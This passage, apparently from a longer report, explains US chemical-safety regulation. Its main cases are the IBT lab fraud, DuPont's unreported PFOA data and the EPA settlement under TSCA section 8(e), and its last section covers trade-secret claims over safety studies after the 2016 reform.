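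After the announcement, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets binding limits, held a hearing in February at which Maltoni presented his results. OSHA cut the limit to 50 ppm in April and, after Maltoni reported tumours at 50 ppm in May, to 1 ppm later in the year. The industry's appeal failed in January 1975. It had predicted costs of up to $90 billion and the loss of two million jobs, but compliance cost $278 million, according to an analysis in 2000.

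### The dispute over the archive

Most of these documents became public through a lawsuit. Billy Baggett, a Louisiana lawyer, represented the widow of a chemical worker who had died of liver angiosarcoma, and the companies sent him hundreds of thousands of pages. Markowitz and Rosner first saw the collection in 1993 and used it for two chapters of their book *Deceit and Denial* (2002). *Reducing toxic risks*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, called the book "carefully documented".

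When Markowitz became an expert witness for another sick worker, the chemical companies hired Philip Scranton, a business historian at Rutgers University, to examine the book. The Nation's *Cancer, Chemicals and History*, which sides with Markowitz and Rosner, describes Scranton's 41-page critique. Scranton accused them of selective quotation, one-sided advocacy and treating separate companies as a single "industry". He also objected that they had suggested reviewers to their publisher and knew who the reviewers were. The companies' lawyers subpoenaed five of those reviewers and asked whether they had checked the footnotes.

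The publisher's choice of reviewers doesn't change what Dow knew in 1973. Selective quotation would matter a great deal, and readers can check for it because many of the documents are online. Markowitz and Rosner answered in History News Network's *The Chemical Industry's Attack on Historians* that Scranton's approach would treat any gap in knowledge as a genuine controversy and give self-serving statements the same weight as other evidence. They are right that an internal memo about liability is usually better evidence of a company's beliefs than its press releases are. Still, the usual account of the July meeting notes leaves out a fact in the companies' favour.

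Both sides had a stake in the outcome. Schachtman Law's *Succès de scandale*, a critical commentary, calls Markowitz and Rosner partisans who present themselves as innocent academics. But they discuss their court work openly in *The Trials and Tribulations of Two Historians* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2009), which describes how they testified for workers and governments while industries recruited their own historians. The companies wrote the secrecy pledge and the 1973 memos, so those documents do not depend on either side's credibility.

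### A laboratory that invented data

In March 1973 the MCA announced a vinyl chloride study of its own. According to NIOSH, the study began with a contract for animal tests at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT). Joseph Calandra, a professor at Northwestern University, had founded IBT in 1953 to test new products for industry. Demand grew because federal agencies required safety data but lacked the staff and laboratories to produce it, so manufacturers paid for the tests and many hired a contractor. *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It* (Rosner and Markowitz, 2023) reports that IBT conducted about 22,000 toxicology studies. This was 35 to 40% of all the tests done in private American laboratories. Nearly half of IBT's studies supported applications for federal approval of products ranging from weedkillers to ice cream colouring.

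In 1976 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected IBT and found that its reports did not match the raw data its technicians had recorded during experiments. Philip Smith, an assistant toxicologist at IBT, later testified that wild rats got into the animal rooms and chewed the feet of caged ones, and that dead rats decomposed until nobody could examine their tissues. He said that when nobody had weighed the animals for a period, Paul Wright, who ran the toxicology laboratory, made up the weights "out of his head". Staff also replaced dead animals with live ones without recording it, which would hide deaths and count animals with shorter exposure as survivors.

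The EPA ordered an audit of the IBT studies behind pesticide approvals, and regulators in Canada and Sweden joined the review, according to *The Amicus Journal* (1983). Most of the studies failed the audit. *"Poison Papers" Snapshot* (2017), a Common Dreams advocacy article based on a transcript of an EPA meeting, reports that the agency accepted that over 80% of IBT's test results were invalid, and puts the share at over 90% by 1983. These percentages cover only the pesticide studies in the EPA audit, not all 22,000 studies. An invalid study was not necessarily faked, because carelessness and lost records can also ruin a study. Invalid studies left it unknown whether the products were dangerous, and Hoffman's *Four indicted for falsifying safety data* reports that IBT had tested some 200 pesticide ingredients. The EPA left the products on the market while manufacturers replaced the missing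 evidence.

### How much the clients knew

A federal grand jury indicted Calandra, Wright and two colleagues, Moreno Keplinger and James Plank, in May 1981. One of the studies at issue tested TCC, an antibacterial ingredient in soap. The report said the rats had been on the study for 24 months, but many had been on it for much less time. It also undercounted the deaths. In August 1983 Wright, Keplinger and Plank were convicted of fraud and sentenced to prison. An appeals court upheld the verdicts in 1985.

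The indictment described a scheme to defraud IBT's clients as well as the government. Monsanto's *Testing fraud* (2005) takes a similar view. It describes the company as one of several manufacturers that had used IBT's results, and says Monsanto repeated all the studies of its Roundup weedkiller. But Wright had worked at Monsanto before IBT and went back in 1972, and the appeals court noted that he committed some of the fraudulent acts while employed at Monsanto. In 1978, federal inspectors examined two other Monsanto studies and found strong signs that the company had known of problems before submitting them. Rosner and Markowitz, who have testified against Monsanto in lawsuits over PCBs (industrial chemicals used in electrical equipment), add evidence from the company's files. When one PCB study disappointed Monsanto, the company sent IBT new samples and asked for repeats "to arrive at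 better conclusions". In 1975 a Monsanto manager asked IBT to change "slightly tumorigenic" in a draft report to "does not appear to be carcinogenic", and Calandra agreed.

A manufacturer can encourage fraud at a contract laboratory without requesting it. The laboratory depends on repeat business, and the manufacturer is likely to prefer a study that finds no harm to one that finds tumours. If the regulator never looks at the raw data, the laboratory can also save money by skipping the work.

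But IBT did not always produce the results its clients wanted. A 1975 paper by Keplinger and colleagues found that vinyl chloride caused cancer in animals, as Maltoni had found. Two later studies by other scientists confirmed this, so the finding does not depend on trusting IBT.

### Good Laboratory Practice

The FDA responded to the scandal with rules called Good Laboratory Practice, which govern how a laboratory runs and documents a study. After learning of the allegations against IBT, the EPA proposed similar standards for tests of pesticides and industrial chemicals, and it adopted them in November 1983 (EPA 1983).

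Before a two-year rat study begins, the laboratory and its client approve a written protocol. It states the study's purpose, the doses, the number of animals and the measurements to take. The scientist in charge can change the plan, but must record each change with a reason, a date and a signature. This makes it harder to end a study early or drop a measurement and then pretend that was always the plan.

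A quality-assurance unit checks the study while it runs. Its members may work for the same laboratory but cannot take part in the study. They visit at intervals, report problems to management and compare the final report with the raw data. Their lists of problems are normally exempt from government inspection, which makes it easier for them to write down what they find.

Technicians must record each measurement promptly, with the date and their initials, and must keep the original entry legible if they correct it. The laboratory then archives these records with the protocol, the final report and preserved specimens such as tissue slides. A second pathologist can examine the same liver tissue years later and may reach a different diagnosis.

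Finally, government inspectors can visit the laboratory and trace a number in the report back to the animal it came from. If a laboratory refuses inspection, the EPA will not treat its data as reliable. Inspectors would have found no dated entries behind Wright's invented weights. A forger could still fabricate the entries, but would have to make them match the feeding records, death records and archived tissue, and get them past the quality-assurance unit. Fraud continued, and Monsanto's 2005 paper also covers a later case at another contractor, Craven Laboratories.

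The rules give regulators a traceable record, but they don't ensure that a study is well designed. The MCA's survey of vinyl chloride workers found that their overall death rate was 75% of that of American men in general. A harmless factory would produce a similar figure, because the general population includes people too ill to work. Experts at NIOSH also objected that the survey had missed about three quarters of the workers with the longest exposure. Joseph Wagoner, who counted only men with more than 15 years of exposure, found 57% more cancer deaths than expected. Perfect records would not have corrected the survey's choice of workers. Similarly, a laboratory could follow every rule in an animal study and still end it before slow-growing tumours appear.

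The manufacturer still chooses and pays the laboratory. Good Laboratory Practice rules make it riskier for a laboratory to invent data to please a client, but the client can still take its next contract elsewhere. The rules also don't require anyone to publish results, so Maltoni's experiments could have met all of them while the secrecy agreement kept the results from NIOSH. Congress addressed that problem separately in 1976, with the duty to report substantial risks.

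## DuPont, PFOA and the duty to report a substantial risk

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which Congress passed in 1976, requires anyone who makes, processes or distributes a chemical to "immediately inform" the head of the EPA if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical poses a substantial risk to people's health or to the environment. They don't have to report if they know that the agency already has adequate information. Had this rule been in force in 1972, the American vinyl chloride companies would probably have had to give the EPA Maltoni's results, despite their promises to his European sponsors.

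### Who must report, and when

The duty applies to importers as well as manufacturers, and EPA's *Reporting a TSCA Chemical Substantial Risk Notice* lists no exemption for small businesses or for research. Independent laboratories have no such duty, according to EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)*, because their clients are responsible for reporting. Industrial Bio-Test would therefore not have had to report an alarming result to EPA under this law, even one from honest testing.

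Employees who understand what a finding means share the duty to report it. Under the EPA's guidance in the Federal Register (2003), they can meet this duty by telling their employer, if the company has set up and publicised a procedure for such reports. The company must then tell them in writing whether it informed the EPA and, if it did not, remind them of their right to do so themselves. The managers in charge of reporting remain personally liable.

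Under the guidance, a finding must reliably link an effect to the chemical, but a company should not wait for proof, and early results from an unfinished study can count. For cancer, birth defects and other grave effects, the chemical's presence on the market is enough evidence of exposure. The company may not weigh the chemical's economic benefits against the risk. It need not report information that only confirms a well-established effect. If the guidance had required stronger evidence, a company could have waited for scientific certainty as long as the cigarette makers did. But the company itself decides whether a finding meets the standard, and if it decides against reporting, the EPA receives no report to check.

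The EPA says that section 8(e) is not meant to make companies search for information about risks either, although deliberately avoiding such information is no excuse.

The EPA's original 1978 guidance defined "immediately" as within 15 working days. In June 2003 the EPA extended this to 30 calendar days, about nine days longer. Companies now have 90 days to report non-emergency contamination and must report emergencies by telephone at once. The guidance is not legally binding, so a company that disagrees with the EPA's reading can argue over what the statute itself requires, as DuPont did.

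### What DuPont learned about its pregnant workers

From 1951 DuPont used PFOA, a detergent-like chemical also known as C-8, to make Teflon products at its Washington Works plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. The human body clears PFOA slowly. In a 2005 memo explaining their settlement with DuPont, EPA lawyers put the half-life at about 4.4 years, so someone who stopped taking in PFOA would still have about 62% of it in their body after three years.

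In March 1981, 3M, which supplied DuPont with PFOA, found eye defects in the fetuses of exposed rats. 3M sent the EPA a substantial-risk report, as Congress intended companies to do, and told DuPont. DuPont's medical director noted that about 50 women at Parkersburg might have had contact with the chemical and that at least three were pregnant. By mid-April DuPont had a 19-page proposal to study its workers' pregnancies. The proposal appears in the EPA's list of exhibits for the later case.

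The Environmental Working Group (EWG), a campaign organisation, said in a petition to the EPA that DuPont had tested eight pregnant employees and found PFOA in the blood of seven. According to EWG, DuPont also found PFOA in one baby's umbilical cord blood, at 0.055 parts per million, and in another baby's blood. DuPont recorded the outcomes of seven births. One baby had a nostril and eye defect, and another had an "unconfirmed" defect of the eye and tear duct.

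Two defects in seven births is more than one would expect. About 3% of babies have a major birth defect, so the chance of two or more among seven is

$$1 - 0.97^7 - 7 \times 0.03 \times 0.97^6 \approx 1.7\%.$$

If the unconfirmed defect was not real, only one remains, and the chance of at least one defect among seven births is about 19%. The human cases were more worrying at the time because they resembled the rat result, but later work traced the rat defects to the way the laboratory had sliced the tissue. The birth records were therefore a reason to investigate further, but they did not show that PFOA had harmed the babies.

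The blood results were much clearer, because a single umbilical cord containing PFOA is good evidence that the chemical can pass from a mother to her fetus. In March 1982 a DuPont scientist wrote to the EPA about this transfer in rats, but DuPont did not send the human data. In 1997 the EPA asked for "known toxicological information" about PFOA under the plant's hazardous waste permit, and DuPont left the human data out of its answer.

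### What DuPont found in the drinking water

DuPont was sampling local water for PFOA by 1984. In June 1991 one of its committees set an exposure guideline of 1 part per billion (ppb) for drinking water, which DuPont later described as provisional until the following February. That same month DuPont detected PFOA in a new well at Lubeck, less than three miles from the plant. EPA lawyers told a judge that the company then reviewed its water results since 1984, including one of 3.9 ppb, to decide whether to report them under section 8(e). The company decided not to report them.

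DuPont could point to some confusion about the rules. On June 20, six days before the review began, the EPA had suspended part of its guidance on contamination because companies found it unclear, though the agency said the duty in the statute still applied. But DuPont had found PFOA in drinking water at almost four times the level it had just chosen as its guideline, and it could have asked the EPA whether that was reportable.

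### How the documents reached the EPA

The EPA learned of the human blood data from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had sued DuPont in 1999 on behalf of a farmer whose cattle were dying beside a company landfill. Bilott obtained DuPont's internal documents through litigation. On March 6, 2001, he sent the EPA a 951-page submission that included the 1981 results and evidence of the contaminated water. Local residents filed a class action that August.

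The EPA did not file a complaint until July 2004. Before then, EWG had drawn attention to the birth records. *DuPont and EPA at Odds over Teflon Chemistry*, from the flooring trade site FloorDaily, credits the group with finding a document in court papers that the government then pursued. In June 2003, in *TSCA Section 8(e) PFOA Reporting Requirements* (2003), DuPont rejected what it called "certain unwarranted allegations".

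The complaint covered the 1981 blood data, the drinking water and the incomplete answer of 1997. During the case, DuPont received blood results for twelve people living near the plant. Their PFOA levels ranged from 15.7 to 128 ppb, compared with a national average of about 5 ppb. DuPont had the results by August 5, 2004, so its 30-day deadline to report them was September 4. Bilott, rather than DuPont, sent them to the EPA on September 15. The EPA added a fourth count for the delay. Its penalty policy suggested a fine of $42,250 for that count.

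Four more counts came from information that DuPont supplied during settlement talks. One concerned blood tests on ten other residents. The rest concerned three 1997 inhalation studies on rats, which EPA staff found in 41 boxes of documents. DuPont claimed the identities of the three chemicals tested as trade secrets. The EPA had already received most of the material in the boxes, so DuPont had not ignored the reporting system entirely.

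### DuPont's reading of the law

DuPont argued that its 1981 human blood data did not show a substantial risk and merely confirmed similar findings in animals, which it had already reported. The EPA replied that it had no other human data on transfer to the fetus. The agency had the better argument, because a regulator who knows that a chemical crosses the placenta in rats still has to find out whether it does so in people.

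DuPont and the EPA also disagreed about how long the duty to report lasted. A DuPont lawyer said that it had "a distinct beginning and a distinct end". US law generally gives the government five years to seek a civil penalty, so under DuPont's reading, a company that missed its deadline in 1981 might have escaped a penalty by staying silent until 1986. The EPA argued that each day of silence was a new violation. Its own appeals board had supported this theory in other cases, but DuPont could still have asked the courts to limit the penalty to the last five years.

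DuPont's defence on the drinking water relied on an agreement with the EPA. In 1996 the agency had promised not to seek penalties over contamination data that predated its final revised guidance, which it did not publish until June 2003. Read literally, the promise covered everything DuPont had found in the water up to then. The EPA's lawyers said it did not cover 1991 to 1996. The judge, Barbara Gunning, wrote that she was "having great difficulty making sense" of the documents and refused to decide the question without a hearing.

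### The settlement

The parties settled in December 2005, before that hearing, and DuPont did not admit liability. EPA (2005) announced a penalty of $10.25 million, the largest civil administrative penalty in its history. DuPont also agreed to spend $5 million testing whether nine of its products broke down into PFOA, and $1.25 million supporting safer chemistry lessons in local schools.

The law allowed far more. For the 1981 blood data alone, the EPA counted 5,709 days at $25,000 and 1,495 days at $27,500:

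$$5{,}709 \times 25{,}000 + 1{,}495 \times 27{,}500 = \$183{,}837{,}500.$$

The agency could expect this amount only if it won two arguments. It had to show that the silence had "directly disrupted" its work on PFOA, since otherwise its policy divided the daily rate by 30. It also had to recover penalties for the whole period, not just the final five years. The combinations give very different maximums for the 1981 data:

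| | Penalties from 1981 | Last five years only |
|---|---|---|
| Directly disrupted the EPA's work | $183.8 million | $16.6 million |
| Did not directly disrupt it | $6.1 million | $0.6 million |

If the EPA had lost completely on the time limit, it would have won no penalty. No judge had ever imposed the full daily maximum under section 8(e), and the largest earlier settlements were $1 million each. The EPA's decision to accept $10.25 million was therefore reasonable, although the amount was under 6% of the maximum on one of the eight counts.

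DuPont's products made with PFOA or related chemicals brought in roughly $1 billion a year at the time, so the penalty equalled about four days of those sales. According to the EPA's memo, DuPont's economic benefit from the first four violations was much less than the penalty. The agency's methods for reporting cases presumably counted the savings from not filing but excluded the value of two decades of sales without closer regulation. If a company expects a truthful report to threaten products with sales this large, a penalty this small gives it little reason to file.

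The case did have some effect on other companies. After the first complaint, the EPA received significantly more substantial-risk reports and voluntary submissions.

### The C8 Science Panel

The residents' class action produced much better evidence about PFOA's effects than the EPA's case did. In August 2004 DuPont's general counsel, Stacey Mobley, told the New York Times that over 50 years of experience and extensive studies showed that PFOA did not harm human health. The class action was later settled, and the settlement left it to an independent panel to decide whether that claim was true. DuPont Shareholders for Fair Value's *The Shareholder's Right to Know More*, a campaign report, puts the settlement's initial cost at $108 million, with further payments depending on what the panel found.

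Lawyers for the two sides jointly chose a panel of three epidemiologists, Tony Fletcher, David Savitz and Kyle Steenland, and DuPont paid for their work. About 69,000 people who had drunk the contaminated water filled in health questionnaires in 2005 and 2006, and most of them gave blood. The panel also estimated how much PFOA people had taken in over the years and checked many of the reported diseases against medical records. For each disease, it then asked whether a connection with PFOA among the class members was more likely than not.

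In 2011 and 2012 the panel reported such a "probable link" for six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy. It found no probable link among these residents for dozens of others, including birth defects, the concern that had prompted DuPont's 1981 study. Several of the six conditions had little to do with that study.

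DuPont paid for this research, as the tobacco companies had paid for theirs, but had much less control over it. It could not choose the scientists alone, stop the work when results looked bad, or reject the conclusions. Both sides had agreed, before knowing the results, that if the panel found a link between PFOA and a disease, DuPont could not deny in a class member's lawsuit that PFOA was capable of causing it, and that if the panel found no link, class members would lose the right to sue over that disease. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, the company it had spun off to run its Teflon business, agreed to pay $671 million to settle about 3,550 lawsuits. That was about 65 times the penalty for failing to report.

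It is hard to say how much harm a report in 1981 would have prevented. The data on eight women could not have shown a link with kidney cancer. But the EPA could have asked for more tests and looked for PFOA in the water, and the residents might have had their large study, or filters on their wells, twenty years earlier.

### The Compliance Audit Program

The EPA had suspected for years that companies were failing to report. In February 1991 it offered them the Compliance Audit Program. A company that searched its files and handed over old studies would pay a fixed amount for each late one, generally $6,000, or $15,000 if the study concerned effects on people. No company would pay more than $1 million. At $6,000 each, a company would reach that limit with its 167th study and pay nothing for any others.

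By the time the programme ended in 1996, companies had submitted more than 10,000 studies and reports. These submissions suggest that failure to report was widespread during the law's first 14 years, and show that companies can disclose evidence quickly when they know in advance what it will cost them. The price was low, and companies that had reported on time may well have resented that, but the EPA would have struggled to find thousands of unknown studies through inspections.

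DuPont joined the programme in July 1991, just after reviewing its water results. Submitting the 1981 blood data would have cost it at most $15,000 under the programme's terms, but it still did not submit them. It may have sincerely believed that they were not reportable, and an amnesty does not bring in evidence that a company has decided it has no duty to report.

The programme also weakened the later case against DuPont. The EPA had planned a second phase for contamination data, once it had written clearer guidance, but it cancelled that phase in 1996. DuPont used the promise that the EPA gave participants in exchange as its defence on the drinking water.

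Late reports continued to turn up. In 2006 3M paid about $1.5 million to settle 244 alleged TSCA violations, some of which involved late risk information on PFOA and related chemicals. It had disclosed them after auditing its own files. 3M had reported promptly on the rats in 1981, but it was not always so prompt. In 2010 DuPont paid $3.3 million over 57 inhalation studies that the EPA said it had reported late. That is about $58,000 a study, nearly ten times the rate under the audit programme, but still a small sum for a company of DuPont's size.

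### Reports that the EPA left unpublished

DuPont did report on GenX, which it introduced to replace PFOA. Between 2006 and 2013 it sent the EPA 16 substantial-risk reports, which included animal studies showing cancer and reproductive problems. According to The Intercept's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* (2021), the agency took no action on them for years, although they were in its public database, ChemView. Meanwhile GenX entered the drinking water of more than a million people in North Carolina. In October 2021 the EPA published assessments, based largely on DuPont's reports, that found GenX highly toxic.

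In 2019 the EPA almost stopped publishing new reports. It had posted 569 in 2018, but in the nearly three years from January 2019 it received at least 1,240 and posted one. Two EPA scientists told The Intercept that the reports went into "a black hole" where nobody evaluated them. The agency denied this, saying that staff reviewed every report promptly but that it lacked the money to publish them. Some critics suspected industry pressure, but Bloomberg Law's *EPA Resumes Posting Chemical Risk Data to Agency Website* (2022) reports that posting stopped because the employee who updated the database had retired. The EPA resumed posting in early 2022, less than a month after an advocacy group sued. By that November it had published more than 3,300 overdue notices and promised to post new ones within about a week (EPA, 2022).

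The EPA later confirmed at least part of the scientists' complaint. In October 2025 it announced that it had cleared a backlog of more than 3,000 reports that "needed review and routing" and had flagged 920 of them as being of high interest (EPA, 2025). The Trump administration had a political reason to stress the backlog, which it said had grown over the previous four years, but the backlog's existence shows that staff had not reviewed every report promptly. The EPA now sends weekly alerts to staff whose work a new report may affect.

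Reporting substantial risks costs industry little. The Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) estimates that about 40 companies will make 552 submissions a year, up from 343 in the previous estimate, at a total cost of $2.8 million. That averages about $5,100 and 50 hours of work per submission. The EPA initially screens every report, but says that receiving one does not necessarily trigger immediate regulatory action.

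## Trade-secret claims over chemical safety data and the 2016 reform

The public may see only part of the evidence that a company gives the EPA in a substantial-risk report. Section 14 of TSCA lets a company claim that information it submits is confidential business information (CBI), a trade or commercial secret that the EPA must not publish. DuPont made this claim for the names of the chemicals in the three rat inhalation studies that surfaced during the PFOA case.

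Outsiders can do little with a study that doesn't name the chemical. They may learn that some substance causes tumours in rats, but they can't look for it in drinking water, compare the result with other research, or repeat the test. The EPA knows the name and could do all of this, but it took no action for years on DuPont's reports about GenX.

### Secrecy before 2016

For decades, the EPA generally treated a company's confidentiality claim as valid unless another law required disclosure or the agency's lawyers ruled against it, and claims did not expire. Companies file a premanufacture notice before they make a new chemical. In 2005 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that about 95% of these notices contained information the company claimed as confidential. The EPA challenged about 14 claims a year, and companies withdrew nearly all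 of those.

The EPA picked these claims because it thought they were both inappropriate and important, so they don't show that nearly all claims were bad. Most were claims over safety studies of chemicals already in use. But they do suggest that a weak claim could last indefinitely if nobody at the agency had time to object. A 1992 EPA study had already found extensive problems with inappropriate claims. The agency then planned to require senior company officials to certify claims and companies to reassert them after some time, but dropped most of the plan. Industry representatives told GAO they had no objection in principle to reasserting claims after five years or more.

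Secrecy also kept information from state governments. In one study done with the cooperation of the EPA and chemical companies, Illinois officials used toxicity data submitted under TSCA to identify highly toxic substances that belonged in emergency plans. They also found that companies had given the EPA information they had not given Illinois, possibly in violation of state rules.

Safety studies were supposed to be an exception to trade-secret protection. The old section 14 already allowed the EPA to disclose them (U.S. Code, 2005), but companies and the EPA disagreed about whether the chemical's name was part of the study. EWG describes an EPA policy announcement that the name was part of the study, and that a company could not normally withhold it unless it revealed a manufacturing process or the proportions of a mixture. An article in Chemical Regulation Reporter (2018) argued on the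 industry's side that Congress meant to protect secret chemical identities while giving the public what it needs to evaluate the studies. A toxicologist could judge whether an experiment was sound from a study that omitted the chemical's name, but people living near a factory could not tell whether the result was relevant to them.

### What the Lautenberg Act changed

In June 2016 Congress rewrote section 14 as part of the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. The current text is in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 2613*.

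Some information gets no protection. A company cannot keep secret a general description of how it makes a chemical or what people use it for, and the EPA can publish total production volumes, at least as ranges. If the EPA bans a chemical or phases it out, it presumes that related information is no longer protected, although the manufacturer can argue for an exception. Health and safety studies also remain unprotected if the chemical is on the market, or if the law requires testing or advance notice of it. The two old exceptions, for manufacturing processes and for the proportions of a mixture, still apply.

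The EPA does not necessarily publish information that has lost protection. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the D.C. Circuit held that TSCA permits the agency to disclose non-confidential information but usually doesn't require it to. The EPA cannot refuse a freedom-of-information request for a safety study on grounds of commercial confidentiality, but the requester has to know or guess that the study exists.

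For most other information, a company must now justify its claim when it files, and a senior official must certify that the justification is true. Congress exempted several categories from this requirement, including details of manufacturing processes, customers, sales, exact production volumes, the specific uses of a chemical, and the names of chemicals not yet on the market. These exemptions spare companies a lot of paperwork over ordinary commercial secrets, but they also cover data on use and volume that a scientist would want when estimating how many people a chemical reaches.

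The EPA must review every claim over the name of a chemical on the market, and at least a quarter of the other claims that need justification. It has 90 days to decide. If it misses the deadline, the claim stands. Letting the claim lapse instead would have punished companies for the agency's slowness, but the rule Congress chose keeps information secret for longer whenever the agency is late.

Claims that need justification expire after ten years. The EPA must warn the company at least 60 days before a claim expires, and a company that wants an extension must request it, with fresh reasons, at least 30 days before. A claim can have any number of ten-year extensions. Claims for information exempt from the justification requirement don't expire automatically.

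Congress also widened access for people who need the information for their work:

| Who | What they must do first |
|---|---|
| State, local and tribal governments | Ask in writing, and have an agreement with the EPA to protect the information |
| Doctors and nurses treating a patient, and government health or environmental staff | Explain the need in writing and sign a confidentiality agreement |
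| Doctors, poison centres, firefighters, police and other responders in an emergency | Ask; the company can demand the paperwork afterwards |

Doctors can tell the patient what they learn, but they cannot use it for purposes outside their agreement, and anyone who wilfully discloses it to someone not entitled to receive it risks up to a year in prison. So a doctor who treats three workers for the same rare tumour could find out what they had inhaled, but might not be free to name it in a medical journal to warn other doctors. The EPA must disclose a secret if it decides that disclosure is necessary to protect people against an unreasonable risk, and it may not consider the cost to the company.

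### One claim from filing to decision

Suppose a company sells a solvent additive, and a study it commissioned finds liver tumours in rats. The company sends the study to the EPA as a substantial-risk report and claims the additive's name as confidential. The EPA's *Confidential Business Information Claims Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2023) sets the procedure for such claims and gathers most of the agency's requirements for them in one rule.

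The company files electronically and must explain why disclosure is likely to cause substantial harm to its competitive position and what it has done to keep the name secret. It must also say whether the name appears in a patent, safety data sheet or other public document, and whether a competitor could identify the additive by buying the product and analysing it. If the company says the chemical is not publicly known to be on the US market, it must certify that it searched the internet for it and give the date of the search.

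The company also supplies a public copy of the study with only the claimed information removed. It replaces the chemical's real name with a generic one, which can usually disguise just one part of the chemical's structure. For instance, it might replace "chloro" with "halo", so readers know the molecule contains chlorine or a related element but not which one.

If any of this is missing, the EPA pauses its review and gives the company up to ten business days to fix it. The agency then has 90 days to decide whether the name meets the tests for secrecy. Because the name comes from a safety study of a chemical already on sale, the company has to show that disclosing it would cause commercial harm and would also reveal either how the company makes the additive or the proportions of a mixture. Some names do reveal much of how a substance is made, because chemists identify some substances partly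 by the ingredients that react to form them.

If the additive has an ordinary name that reveals no process, the EPA should deny the claim. It sends the company its reasons and waits 30 days, during which the company can sue in federal district court. If the company sues, the EPA normally cannot publish the name until the court rules. If it doesn't sue, it is supposed to submit a new public copy with the name restored, and if it hasn't done so within 30 days, the EPA can release the name itself. If every deadline is met and there is no lawsuit, the public could learn the name about four and a half months after the company filed the study.

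If the EPA approves the claim, the additive's name stays secret for ten years. The agency assigns the additive a unique identifier and attaches it to the non-confidential information it holds on the substance. Readers can then tell that two studies concern the same chemical, even if they don't know its name.

But if the company submits the study before it starts selling the additive, it doesn't have to justify keeping the name secret, and the EPA doesn't routinely review the claim. When production begins, the company files another notice. The EPA reviews the claim in that notice but doesn't reopen the claim over the earlier study. Before the reform, EPA regulations required companies to justify their pre-market claims again once the chemical was on sale. The agency concluded that Congress's new exemption ruled this out, and the D.C. Circuit agreed. An outsider can still force a review with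 a freedom-of-information request.

### Who ran the study, and who paid for it

The 2023 rule also lets companies remove from safety studies their own name, their internal product codes, and the laboratory's name if the company owns the laboratory or has close ties to it. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), an advocacy group, challenged this in court, arguing that the whole document is the "study" and that readers need such details to judge how reliable it is.

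The D.C. Circuit rejected the argument. Judge Edwards wrote that a study means the evaluation of a chemical's effects and the data behind it, and that a detail does not become part of the evaluation just because a member of the public finds it useful. This is a reasonable reading of the statute, which provides for documents that contain both protected and unprotected information. But EDF was right about reliability. In the reviews of passive smoking, authors' ties to the industry predicted the conclusions, while article quality did not, so readers have good reason to ask whether the manufacturer tested its own product. The rule at least requires companies to name most independent laboratories, so if another Industrial Bio-Test came to light, outsiders could work out which studies it had run.

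Industry won its own challenge in the same case. Companies further down the supply chain often know a secret chemical only by a six-digit public number. Under the EPA's rule, a manufacturer could lose its trade secret if an importer reported that number without claiming secrecy for the name, which the importer did not know. This could happen even if the EPA had already accepted the manufacturer's reasons for secrecy. The court struck down that part of the rule.

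The industry also makes a broader argument about investment. Bergeson, Roberts and Engler (2019) point out that safety studies are expensive, and argue that access to them should reflect the intellectual property involved. If a rival could use a published study to get its own product approved abroad, the company that paid for the research would be subsidising a competitor. This is a good reason to restrict what competitors can do with a full report, but a weaker one for hiding a chemical's name from the people exposed to it. US pesticide law offers a compromise for some data. People can see it if they certify that they are not acting for a company that makes or sells pesticides in other countries, and a university toxicologist could easily certify that.

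### What the EPA has decided

At first, the EPA seemed to approve confidentiality claims almost automatically. National Law Review's *EPA Publishes TSCA CBI Review Statistics* reports that by June 2019 the agency had approved every claim under review in 523 cases and denied every claim in five. EDF found that the EPA had approved 97.8% of claims in whole or in part in an early set of decisions. In 608 of the full approvals, the agency gave the same explanation, that the "substantiation adequately supported all CBI claims". Readers couldn't tell from this explanation what the EPA had agreed to keep secret, except where the claim concerned a chemical's name.

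Denials then became much more common, as EPA's *Statistics for the TSCA CBI Review Program* and two earlier editions of the same figures show:

| Cases decided since June 2016 | By June 2020 | By October 2024 | By April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims approved | 882 | 6,333 | 6,483 |
| All claims denied | 602 | 2,846 | 3,042 |
| Some approved, some denied | 97 | 1,050 | 1,168 |
| Total | 1,581 | 10,229 | 10,693 |

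By April 2025 the EPA had denied 28% of the cases outright and another 11% in part, so more than 4,000 cases contained at least one claim that failed review. (In 2021 it began counting each chemical in a joint submission separately, so the 2020 column is not strictly comparable.) Under the old system, with 14 challenges a year, nearly all of these claims would have stood. A denial doesn't prove that a company was hiding a danger, or even that it knowingly made a weak claim, because the EPA can also deny a claim for lack of proper paperwork.

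The checking is slow. In April 2025 about 7,400 cases were still under review, and the names stayed secret in the meantime. (EPA's table appears to say 17,364, but the first digit is almost certainly a stray footnote mark, since the agency's other totals allow for only about 7,500.) The EPA had received 1,948 new cases in the previous six months, so at least 5,400 of the pending cases must have been waiting for more than six months, at least twice the 90-day limit. Some of these may be older chemicals already on the EPA's inventory of substances in US commerce, which have a separate deadline. The agency had moved that deadline from February 2024 to February 2026, and it reported that computer problems had delayed some of the decisions.

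Cost to industry doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle. The EPA estimated that its 2023 rule would cost about 1,100 firms a total of $273,000 in the first year, or roughly $250 each. That covers only the changes in the rule, not the whole expense of defending a claim, but it is far less than the price of an animal study.

### The first claims expire

The ten-year limit took effect in June 2026. On April 23 the EPA had published its first list of expiring claims, which contained 294 claims filed in the first weeks after the reform. The law firm Wiley's *EPA Releases First List of CBI Claims Scheduled to Expire* (2026) notes that some were in substantial-risk reports. The EPA opened an online tool for extension requests, the earliest of which were due on May 22, and planned to update the list monthly. By June, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026), claims had begun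 to expire and the agency was sending companies advance notices. Steptoe's *EPA Prepares for TSCA CBI Sunset Amid Industry Concerns and Litigation* estimates that several thousand submissions will be affected by the end of 2027.

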